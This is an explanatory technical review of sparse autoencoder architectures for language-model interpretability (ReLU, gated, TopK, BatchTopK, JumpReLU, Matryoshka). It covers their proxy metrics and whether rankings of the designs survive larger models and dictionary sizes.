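# Do rankings of sparse autoencoder designs and their proxy metrics hold across model and dictionary size?

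## What sparse autoencoders do, and what it means for a ranking to hold

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a list of components, most of which are inactive at any moment. Researchers hope that a person can understand each component separately. In interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, researchers use SAEs to find concepts inside a model, steer its output toward or away from them, and remove knowledge from it. SAE designs include the standard ReLU, gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Researchers have mostly ranked these designs by how accurately they reproduce the model's internal state while using few components, and mostly on small language models with SAEs of moderate size. The ranking may not hold at larger sizes, and it may have little to do with how useful the SAEs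 are.

### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries.

Most entries, or neurons, don't stand for a single concept, which makes interpretability harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

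The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts, or "features", than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of the others, but this seldom happens when features are rare because they are seldom active together.

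*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how rarely collisions between features can cause errors. Two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The positive part of h gives the first feature, and the negative part gives the second. Both readings are right unless the two features occur together, which happens with probability p². In that case h is 0 and neither feature is detected. If each feature occurs on one token in a hundred, the readout fails on one token in ten thousand.

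SAEs are based on the idea that a model represents very many features, of which only a few are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Bricken's group applied SAEs to language models to separate the features that share these neurons, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

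Write x for the activation. The encoder turns x into a code h, the decoder turns h into a reconstruction x̂, and training minimises a loss L:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so many entries of h can be exactly zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and its column in D is its direction in activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of the directions of the latents that fire, each multiplied by how strongly it fires, plus c. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher picks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The standard recipe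 also holds every column of D at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the columns to compensate.

For example, in a space with one axis for red and one for blue, purple is the point (1, 1). An SAE with a red latent and a blue latent reproduces purple exactly by firing both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If we add a latent that points at purple, along (0.71, 0.71), it reproduces the same point alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower with the purple latent, whether purple is a feature in its own right or just a combination of red and blue.

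### Size, sparsity and fidelity

The dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents, which the researcher chooses. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. The dictionary size is separate from the number of features the language model actually has, which is unknown.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. An ordinary SAE for GPT-2, which Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, take as their reference case, has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, so about one latent in 385 fires on a typical token. (The loss above penalises total strength instead of this count because a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.)

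For fidelity there are two common measures. Squared error compares the reconstruction with the activation number by number, and it treats an error that changes the model's behaviour the same as an equally large one that does nothing. Loss recovered looks at behaviour. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation and record its prediction loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They then place that loss on a scale between the intact model and a model whose activation they have overwritten with zeros. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it as

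loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H₀ the loss with zeros, and H* the loss with the reconstruction. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.5, the zeros raise it to 12, and the reconstruction gives 2.6. Then loss recovered is (2.6 − 12) / (2.5 − 12) = 9.4 / 9.5, or 0.989.

That score is close to perfect largely because zeroing the activations damages the model so much. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 2.7, would still score 0.979. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, which usually hurts the model less. If the loss with that baseline were 7, the first SAE, unchanged, would score 0.978. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that scores with the two baselines are not comparable.

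One SAE gives one point on a chart of fidelity against L0. Training the same design at other sparsity settings gives more points, and the best fidelity at each L0 forms the sparsity–fidelity frontier. A design wins when its frontier lies above the others. Two frontiers can cross, so a claim that one design beats another must specify the L0.

### Why researchers rely on proxies

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so we can't grade an SAE in the natural way, by comparing its latents with those features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason SAEs are harder to benchmark than most machine-learning systems. There is also no settled definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably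 devote a neuron. They worked with the last while admitting that it is slightly circular. Bricken's group spent "quite some time" looking for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

Researchers therefore use a proxy metric, a score that stands in for usefulness because it is easier to compute. The main one is how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. This is sensible because a short list of active latents is easier to read than a long one, and a list that fails to reproduce the activation has left something out. But Karvonen and colleagues observe that in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly and give no insight into the model.

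Ayonrinde and colleagues work this case out for GPT-2. They give the SAE one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, or 50,257¹²⁸ latents for a vocabulary of 50,257. Each activation then has its own latent, so squared error is zero, L0 is 1, and no other SAE can do better on the frontier. But this SAE is a lookup table. When a latent fires, a researcher learns only which text went in, and they already knew that.

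No one could build that SAE, but the same incentive exists at ordinary sizes. An SAE can represent two features, A and B, with two latents, or it can use three: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The reconstruction is identical, but with three latents L0 is lower by the probability that A and B occur together. If each feature occurs on 10% of tokens and they occur together on 4%, the two-latent version averages 0.20 active latents per token and the three-latent version averages 0.16. The latent for both together is like the purple latent, and a wider dictionary has more room for latents of that kind.

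Ayonrinde's group propose counting bits instead. Their bound on description length is L0 × (B + log₂ D), where B is the number of bits per latent strength and D is here the dictionary size. With B at 7, the ordinary GPT-2 SAE needs about 1,405 bits per token, the raw activation 5,376, and the lookup table about 2,006. (The paper prints 13,993 for the table, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) Either figure for the table is higher than the SAE's, so this equally reasonable proxy reverses the frontier's ranking of the two. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, since its reconstruction is imperfect and the other two are exact.

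### Five premises

Someone who picks an SAE design for a large language model because it had the best reconstruction on a small one is relying on all of these claims:

1. The ranking is real where researchers measured it. The winning design won because of its design, and would win again with a new random seed or equally careful tuning of its rivals.
2. The tests of usefulness can tell a better SAE from a worse one.
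3. The order of the designs survives a larger dictionary.
4. The order survives a larger language model.
5. A better score on the proxy means a more useful SAE.

Each of these could be false while the rest are true. A design might reconstruct best at every width and on every language model and still be no better at detecting a concept. Another might be the most useful on a small model for reasons that disappear on a large one. The dependence between usefulness and the tests of it is probably the easiest to overlook. If better reconstruction fails to predict a better result on some test, the proxy may be bad, or the test may be too noisy to detect a real improvement, and only a separate check of the test can show which. Chanin warns against skipping that check because researchers build on whichever variant won last time, so a noisy score can lead them to pursue changes that improve nothing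 and miss real improvements.

Dictionary size and model size need separate treatment because they tend to grow together in practice. Karvonen's group trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents on two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million latents. If a ranking changed between those two settings, we could not tell from the change alone whether the larger dictionary or the larger model was responsible.

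### Three senses of "holds"

When researchers report that a ranking holds at a larger size, they may mean only that the same design still comes first, even if the order below it changes. That is enough for someone choosing a single SAE. They may also mean, more strictly, that the whole order stays the same, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from the ranking what makes a design good.

The strictest sense of holding is that the margins stay the same. Suppose one design recovers 0.989 of the loss on a small model and its rival 0.979, while on a large model the figures are 0.990 and 0.989. The winner and the order have both held, but the lead has shrunk from 0.010 to 0.001, leaving little reason to prefer the winner. Margins also need to be compared with the noise in the test. Chanin ran the same evaluations five times on one unchanged SAE. For a common test that classifies a concept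 from a single latent, he found that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 before the gap is credible at the 95% level. A single-run lead of 0.02 on that test is too small to distinguish from noise at any model or dictionary size, so it can't show whether a margin holds.

For agreement between whole orders the standard measure is Kendall's τ. Take every possible pair of designs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same member ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

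τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose five designs rank A, B, C, D, E on a small model and A, B, D, C, E on a large one. Of the ten pairs of designs, only C and D swap order, so nine pairs are concordant, one is discordant, and τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Identical orders give a τ of 1, fully reversed orders −1, and unrelated orders around 0. The share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ) / 2, so 90% of pairs agree when τ is 0.8 and 65% when it is 0.3.

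τ doesn't show which designs changed places or how large the margins between them are. Swapping A and B in the example would also give 0.8, but the winner would change. If A dropped from first to last and the others kept their order, four pairs would flip and τ would be 0.2.

A high τ is also more likely to arise by chance when there are few designs. Five designs have 120 possible orders, and five of those (the original and the four that swap one pair of neighbours) give a τ of 0.8 or more, so a random order reaches 0.8 about 4% of the time. With three designs, a random order matches the original one time in six.

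Larger collections of SAEs reduce the role of chance, but they usually mix sparsity levels, which can distort τ. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a version of τ that corrects for ties to compare two scores across 90 SAEs, or 4,005 pairs. If sparser SAEs did better on both scores, the pooled τ would be high even if the scores disagreed about every choice of design. Wang's group therefore also computed τ separately within sets of SAEs with about the same L0.

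## How the designs choose which latents are active

All the designs use the same decoder. They differ in how the encoder decides which latents are active and how strongly, and in how training keeps the code sparse. The encoder begins by computing one number per latent, the pre-activation, which measures how well the activation matches that latent:

u = Ex + b

An activation function σ then converts the pre-activations u into the code h = σ(u), setting most entries to zero. The standard design uses ReLU for σ. Most later designs replace ReLU, while Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead.

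### Standard ReLU and shrinkage

Researchers call the standard SAE's penalty on the strengths of its latents the L1 penalty. To see what it does, take an activation with a single dimension and one latent whose direction is 1. The reconstruction is then h itself, and training minimises

(x − h)² + λh, with h ≥ 0

The derivative with respect to h is −2(x − h) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

h = x − λ/2

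or h = 0 if x is below λ/2. With x = 2 and λ = 0.6, h is 1.7. An exact reconstruction would have a loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while h = 1.7 has a loss of 0.3² + 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.11, so the SAE does better by getting the answer wrong. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage. It doesn't make the code any sparser, because the latent is active at 1.7 just as it would be at 2. It also hits weak latents hardest: a loss of 0.3 is 15% of a strength of 2 but 60% of a strength of 0.5.

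*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured shrinkage in SAEs for Gemma-7B, an open Google model with about 7 billion parameters. Its measure, γ, is 1 when reconstructions are the right size and below 1 when they are too small. A standard SAE at layer 20 with an L0 of 10.4 had a γ of 0.773, so multiplying all its reconstructions by 1/0.773, or about 1.29, would have made them more accurate. Another with an L0 of 46.4 had a γ of 0.874. The greater shrinkage at the lower L0 fits the formula, since a sparser code needs a higher λ and a higher λ shrinks the latents more.

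ReLU has another defect that would remain without the penalty. Because feature directions overlap, a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Lowering the bias b removes these false activations, but it also lowers every correct activation by the same amount.

In the gated paper's toy example, the reading averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU that starts at 0 gets the strengths right but fires on half of the tokens that lack the feature. Starting it at 1 reduces that to about 16%, but the output is then the reading minus 1, so a reading of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but distorts other readings, so 1.5 comes out as 1 and 2.5 as 3.

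### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the gated SAE to separate the two decisions. One part of the encoder (the gate) determines whether each latent fires, and the other determines how strongly:

u_gate = E_gate x + b_gate

h = 1[u_gate > 0] × ReLU(E_mag x + b_mag)

The expression 1[u_gate > 0] is 1 for latents whose gate pre-activation is positive and 0 for the rest. The multiplication is done separately for each latent.

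The idea is to penalise only the gate, so that the penalty no longer pulls down the strengths. But the gate is a step function. A small change in its inputs almost never changes its output, so the gradient is zero and training can't adjust it. The group therefore used a loss with three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(u_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen‖²

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, which does have a gradient. On its own, this penalty would push the gates shut, since the main reconstruction sends no gradient back through the step. The third term prevents that by penalizing the error in reconstructing x from the same positive pre-activations through a frozen copy of the decoder. The L1 penalty shrinks these pre-activations, but freezing the copy keeps this from affecting the real decoder. Performance fell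 when the group unfroze the copy.

Two full encoder matrices would increase the SAE's parameters by half. To avoid this, the group made each latent's row in E_mag a positive multiple of its row in E_gate, which leaves only two extra parameters per latent. SAEs with fully separate matrices did slightly worse despite being more flexible. Each training step still takes up to 50% more compute because of the extra reconstruction, so the group compared gated SAEs with standard ones that had 50% more latents.

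Gating removed the shrinkage. At the same layer of Gemma-7B, a gated SAE with an L0 of 10.0 had a γ of 1.003. To test how much of the improvement in reconstruction this explained, the group took a trained standard SAE for a one-layer language model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each latent's strength. This fixed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap to the gated SAE, so they concluded that most of the gain came from learning better directions.

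### TopK

The TopK SAE does away with the sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took up an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013, which is to keep the k largest pre-activations on each token and set the others to zero:

h = TopK(Ex + b)

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Without a penalty on strength there is no shrinkage. The researcher also picks L0 directly by picking k, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try values of λ until one gives the L0 they want. This makes it easier to compare designs at the same L0. (The k largest pre-activations could in principle include negative ones, so the group's code also applies a ReLU, but with reasonable values of k the training curves were indistinguishable.)

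The main danger with TopK is dead latents. A latent that never makes the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and can't recover. Gao et al. counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Large ReLU SAEs also have dead latents. Gao et al. cite one from Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

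They used two remedies. The first is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially looks for the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The other is an auxiliary loss. Let e be the error that the active latents leave, x − x̂, and let ê be an attempt to reconstruct that error using only dead latents. Training then minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

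The auxiliary term gives dead latents a gradient toward reconstructing what the SAE currently misses. According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), researchers usually apply it to the 512 dead latents with the highest pre-activations and set its coefficient α to 1/32. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

### BatchTopK

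TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. Bussmann and colleagues considered this too rigid. Their BatchTopK SAE pools the pre-activations of a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest. The average number of active latents per token is still k, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term.

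The number of active latents in these SAEs varied from token to token. In one SAE, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly the special marker at the start of each text, where the activation carries little information.

A rule that depends on the batch is awkward after training, because a token's code would change with the other tokens in its batch. A fixed cut-off therefore replaces the rule. The cut-off is the smallest activation the rule kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches, and all activations below it become zero.

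### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold θ, which the SAE learns. A pre-activation below θ becomes zero and one above θ passes through unchanged:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of active latents on the token, so each active latent adds a penalty of λ whether it fires at 0.6 or at 6. In the earlier one-dimensional case, switching the latent off adds x² to the loss and keeping it on adds λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, so an x of 0.4 becomes 0 and an x of 2 stays 2.

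The threshold θ is hard to train because the loss gives no gradient for it that gradient-based training can use. Suppose a latent's pre-activation on some token is 0.8. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. When θ passes 0.8, the latent switches off and the loss jumps, so it has no ordinary derivative there.

The solution is to consider the average loss over all tokens. If we raise θ slightly, a few tokens have pre-activations that were just above it and are now just below, so the average changes smoothly even though each token's loss changes in jumps. The group derived its slope:

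d(average loss)/dθ = (I − λ) × p(θ)

p(θ) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, which determines roughly how many tokens a small change in θ affects. I is the rate at which squared error grows as those tokens lose the latent. It equals the average of 2θ d·(x − x̂) over tokens exactly at the threshold, where d is the latent's direction. λ is the amount the penalty falls when one fewer latent is active. If I is smaller than λ, removing the latent from those tokens reduces the penalty more than it increases the error, so training raises the threshold.

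Tokens are hardly ever exactly at the threshold, so the group used those in a narrow window of width ε around it. For a batch of N tokens, they summed I − λ over the tokens in the window and divided by Nε. They implemented this with a straight-through estimator, in which the encoder computes the code with the real step function, but the gradient is computed with an artificial slope that is nonzero only inside the window. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy because it contains very few tokens, while one that is too wide includes tokens too far from the threshold to be relevant. A width of 0.001 worked for language models from a single layer up to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 9B, after the group scaled all activations to the same average size.

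The count penalty affects only the thresholds, so the SAE's other parameters are trained on reconstruction alone, as in TopK. JumpReLU had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss, and it avoids the sorting that TopK needs.

Bussmann and colleagues object that a researcher can't set the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE directly and has to search for it by training with different values of λ. They add that, as a result, the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs whose L0 differed significantly. Such differences matter for any ranking. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty in the JumpReLU paper, λ(‖h‖₀/T − 1)², that lets a researcher choose a target L0, T. The SAEs they trained this way on one layer of Gemma 2 9B ended up close to their targets, with a similar trade-off between fidelity and sparsity.

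### Two tokens through four encoders

The table below shows these activation functions applied to two tokens, which make up the whole batch for BatchTopK. In the ReLU row with lowered biases, every pre-activation is 0.5 lower.

| Activation function | Token A: (2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3, −0.5) | Token B: (1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 0.1, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0) | (1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 0.1, 0) |
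| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.5 | (1.5, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 0, 0) |

On token A, TopK and JumpReLU give the same code. ReLU with lowered biases picks the same two latents, but both activations are 0.5 too weak. On token B, TopK discards a latent at 1.2, even though it kept a weaker one, at 1.1, on token A. BatchTopK keeps the 1.2 latent and drops the 1.1 latent instead.

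JumpReLU keeps both, so it averages 2.5 active latents while the other two designs average 2. If JumpReLU reconstructed these tokens better than TopK, some of the advantage would come from the extra latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The designs so far treat a dictionary as an unordered list, and shuffling the latents would change nothing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design in which order matters, named after Russian nesting dolls. The researcher picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full dictionary. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, as do the first m₂, and so on. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents as

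x̂ᵢ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_{mᵢ}d_{mᵢ} + c

where dⱼ is the direction of latent j. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The loss also includes any sparsity penalty or auxiliary term that the activation function requires. The sizes can stay the same throughout training or change at random with each batch.

Suppose five latents have directions at right angles to each other and strengths (2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0), and together they reconstruct the activation exactly. With sizes 1, 2 and 5, the first latent alone leaves an error of 1.1² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 1.46, the first two leave 0.25, and all five leave none, for a total of 1.71. Swapping the first and fourth latents changes the errors to 5.37, 4.16 and 0, for a total of 9.53. An ordinary SAE would have zero error in either order.

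An early position is therefore most useful for a latent that reduces the error on many tokens. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this encourages early latents to capture broad, frequent features and lets later ones specialise. Nesting is meant to stop specialised latents from absorbing the content of general ones as the dictionary grows. The same paper cautions that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

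Because of the nested loss, we should also expect a Matryoshka SAE to rank lower than an ordinary SAE on reconstruction, even if it achieves what it was designed for. An ordinary SAE minimises the error of the full dictionary, which is just one term in the sum that a Matryoshka SAE minimises. If the two have the same activation function, size and L0, and training finds the best solution for each, the Matryoshka SAE cannot have a lower full-dictionary error than the ordinary one.

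### How the designs are related

A gated encoder with tied weights is a JumpReLU encoder in another notation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved this in the gated paper, before they introduced JumpReLU SAEs. For a single latent, let w be its row in E_gate and ρw its row in E_mag, with ρ positive. The gate is open when w·x + b_gate > 0. Write u for the pre-activation that sets the strength, u = ρw·x + b_mag. Multiplying the gate's condition by ρ and adding b_mag − ρb_gate to both sides turns it into

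u > b_mag − ρb_gate

The latent outputs u above this threshold and 0 below it, which is JumpReLU with θ = b_mag − ρb_gate. With ρ = 1, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −0.5, for example, θ is 0.5. (If the formula gives a negative number, the ReLU on the strength takes over and the threshold is 0.)

After training, BatchTopK becomes a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. *VFUSE* (2026), which applies SAEs to virulent proteins, also describes BatchTopK as a threshold during training, equal to the smallest pre-activation kept in the current batch. We can describe TopK the same way, with a different threshold for each token. In the table, this threshold lies between 0.4 and 1.1 for token A and between 1.2 and 1.3 for token B.

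Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from a single older problem, sparse coding. There the dictionary is fixed, and the task is to find the code h that minimises

½‖x − Dh − c‖² + λR(h)

where R is some penalty on codes that aren't sparse. A standard way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between two operations. It first moves the code in the direction that reduces the squared error. Then it replaces the result, u, with the code v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), a compromise between staying close to u and lowering the penalty.

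If we start from h = 0 and take one step of size 1, the first operation gives u = Dᵀ(x − c). If we replace Dᵀ with a trainable matrix E, and −Dᵀc with a trainable bias b, we get u = Ex + b, the pre-activations of an SAE. The second operation is the activation function, and its form depends on R. In all three cases h can't be negative.

- If R is the sum of the strengths, v = u − λ where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. This is ReLU with a shift.
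- If R is the number of active latents, keeping a latent costs λ and dropping it costs u²/2, so v = u above √(2λ) and 0 below. This is JumpReLU.
- If R allows at most k active latents and is otherwise zero, v keeps the k largest entries. This is TopK.

(The shift is λ here and λ/2 in the earlier derivation because of the ½ in front of the squared error. The same factor explains why the JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) here and √λ there.)

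Zhu and colleagues argue that this explains why JumpReLU and TopK had reconstructed better than ReLU. They say an ordinary ReLU encoder corresponds to a penalty with λ close to zero, while the other two enforce sparsity directly. I don't think the claim about ReLU is quite right for a trained SAE, since the learned bias can supply whatever shift the formula requires. The more important difference is that ReLU subtracts the shift from every active latent, as the table's row with lowered biases illustrates.

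The derivation also shows that the three designs share a weakness. They measure each latent's match with the activation separately, in a single step, without subtracting what the other latents already account for. In the earlier example of the purple point (1, 1), the red, blue and purple latents have pre-activations of 1, 1 and 1.41. A ReLU without a shift keeps all three, so the reconstruction is (2, 2), twice the right size. TopK with k = 1 keeps only purple and reconstructs the point exactly. Training E separately from D lets an SAE correct for some of this overlap. Zhu's group suggest that encoders with several steps would be more accurate but need more computation.

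These designs also don't allow negative latents, so a concept with two opposite poles, such as male and female, needs two latents. Zhu's group proposed AbsTopK, which keeps the entries furthest from zero in either direction. On token A with k = 3, it would keep 2.0, 1.1 and −0.5, whereas TopK would keep 0.4 instead of −0.5. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built a gated version with a threshold on each side of zero in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. But when they examined what the two sides of their latents responded to, without knowing which SAE each latent came from, they rarely found opposites they could name.

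### What to expect from the gaps between designs

Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU encoders apply a cut-off without subtracting it from the latents that pass. This is a reason to expect larger gaps between ReLU and these four than among the four. The gap to ReLU should be widest at low L0, where λ is high and shrinkage is worst.

Part of that gap may be easy to close. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge in the gated paper that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 and add little to the reconstruction. Setting these weak activations to zero after training would amount to giving a standard SAE a JumpReLU. But it wouldn't change the learned directions, which the experiment with frozen directions suggests matter more.

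Correcting shrinkage improves reconstruction but may not make a latent better at detecting its concept. In the one-dimensional case, shrinkage lowers the latent's activation by the same amount on every token where the latent remains active. This doesn't change how those tokens rank by activation, and a classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold.

Encoders of the same form can still learn different dictionaries if their losses differ. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, but never more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents. With the original gated loss, around 40% of latents were dead at one layer, despite periodic resets of dead latents during training. A modified penalty made the resets unnecessary and left the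 trade-off between fidelity and sparsity about the same.

The auxiliary terms can matter even more. When Wieciech and colleagues removed the auxiliary loss from their signed SAE but kept its activation function, 98% of the latents died and loss recovered fell to 0.27. A small lead of one of the four thresholded designs over another could therefore come from the loss, the treatment of dead latents or the tuning. Researchers often have to adjust all three for a new dictionary size or language model, so such leads are the most likely to change.

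## Rankings by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity

Between April and December 2024, four papers each introduced a new SAE design and compared its reconstructions with those of earlier designs. In each paper, the same researchers trained both the new and the earlier SAEs, and the new design reconstructed better than the earlier ones or about as well as the best of them. This pattern could reflect steady progress, or it could reflect researchers taking more care with their own design than with the others. The first premise, that the ranking is real where researchers measured it, therefore needs evidence from outside these papers.

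### The design papers of 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs against standard ReLU ones on a one-layer model, Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B. In the two larger models they covered nine layers and three kinds of activation, namely attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream to which both are added. Gated SAEs had the better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered everywhere, and in many places they needed only half the L0 to recover the same share of the loss, despite having smaller dictionaries. In some places, an SAE with more active latents recovered less of the loss than a sparser one of the same design, which the group attributed to difficulties in training. This scatter is too small to explain a twofold gap in L0, but it could easily change which of two closely matched designs ranks higher.

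Gao and colleagues studied GPT-2 and a family of models built like GPT-4, including GPT-4 itself. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0 and about as well as gated. It also beat ProLU, a design by Glen Taggart that learns a threshold for each latent. A month later, JumpReLU matched or beat TopK on a different language model. JumpReLU and ProLU can have the same activation function and differ only in how training adjusts the threshold and enforces sparsity, so the training method may matter as much as the activation function.

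In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan et al. trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each. They compared JumpReLU with gated and TopK SAEs, but not ReLU. JumpReLU reconstructed better than gated at every L0, and as well as TopK or slightly better. They called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and warned that the results came from a single language model, although unpublished early tests on the Pythia models had looked similar.

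Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at an L0 of 16, 32 and 64, on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models and JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every L0, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at 32 and 64. The group also varied the dictionary size on GPT-2, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, for BatchTopK and TopK. They left JumpReLU out of this test because they couldn't hold its L0 fixed, so their comparison with JumpReLU covers only one dictionary size per language model.

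### What grew when the gap "increases with scale"

Gao's group also reported that TopK's lead over ReLU "increases with scale", where scale means the number of latents, not the size of the language model. At a fixed L0 of 128, error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU as the dictionary grew. (They estimated ReLU's error at 128 by interpolating between SAEs with L0 above and below that value.) They varied the size of the language model in a separate experiment, but only with TopK SAEs, so it can't show whether the order of the designs changes.

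They also fitted a scaling law to TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4. With n latents, of which k are active, it predicts an error of

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so an L of 1 is no better than a constant guess. The first term is proportional to n raised to the power β_n + γ ln k. That power is −0.163 when k is 32 and −0.221 when k is 128, so a wider dictionary helps more when more latents are active. The second term doesn't depend on n, and it sets a floor that no amount of widening can get below.

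For example, with k at 32, widening a dictionary of 131,072 latents by a factor of 16 reduces the first term by 36% and the predicted error from 0.419 to 0.339, with a floor of 0.199. With k at 128, the same widening reduces the first term by 46% and the predicted error from 0.336 to 0.263, with a floor of 0.177.

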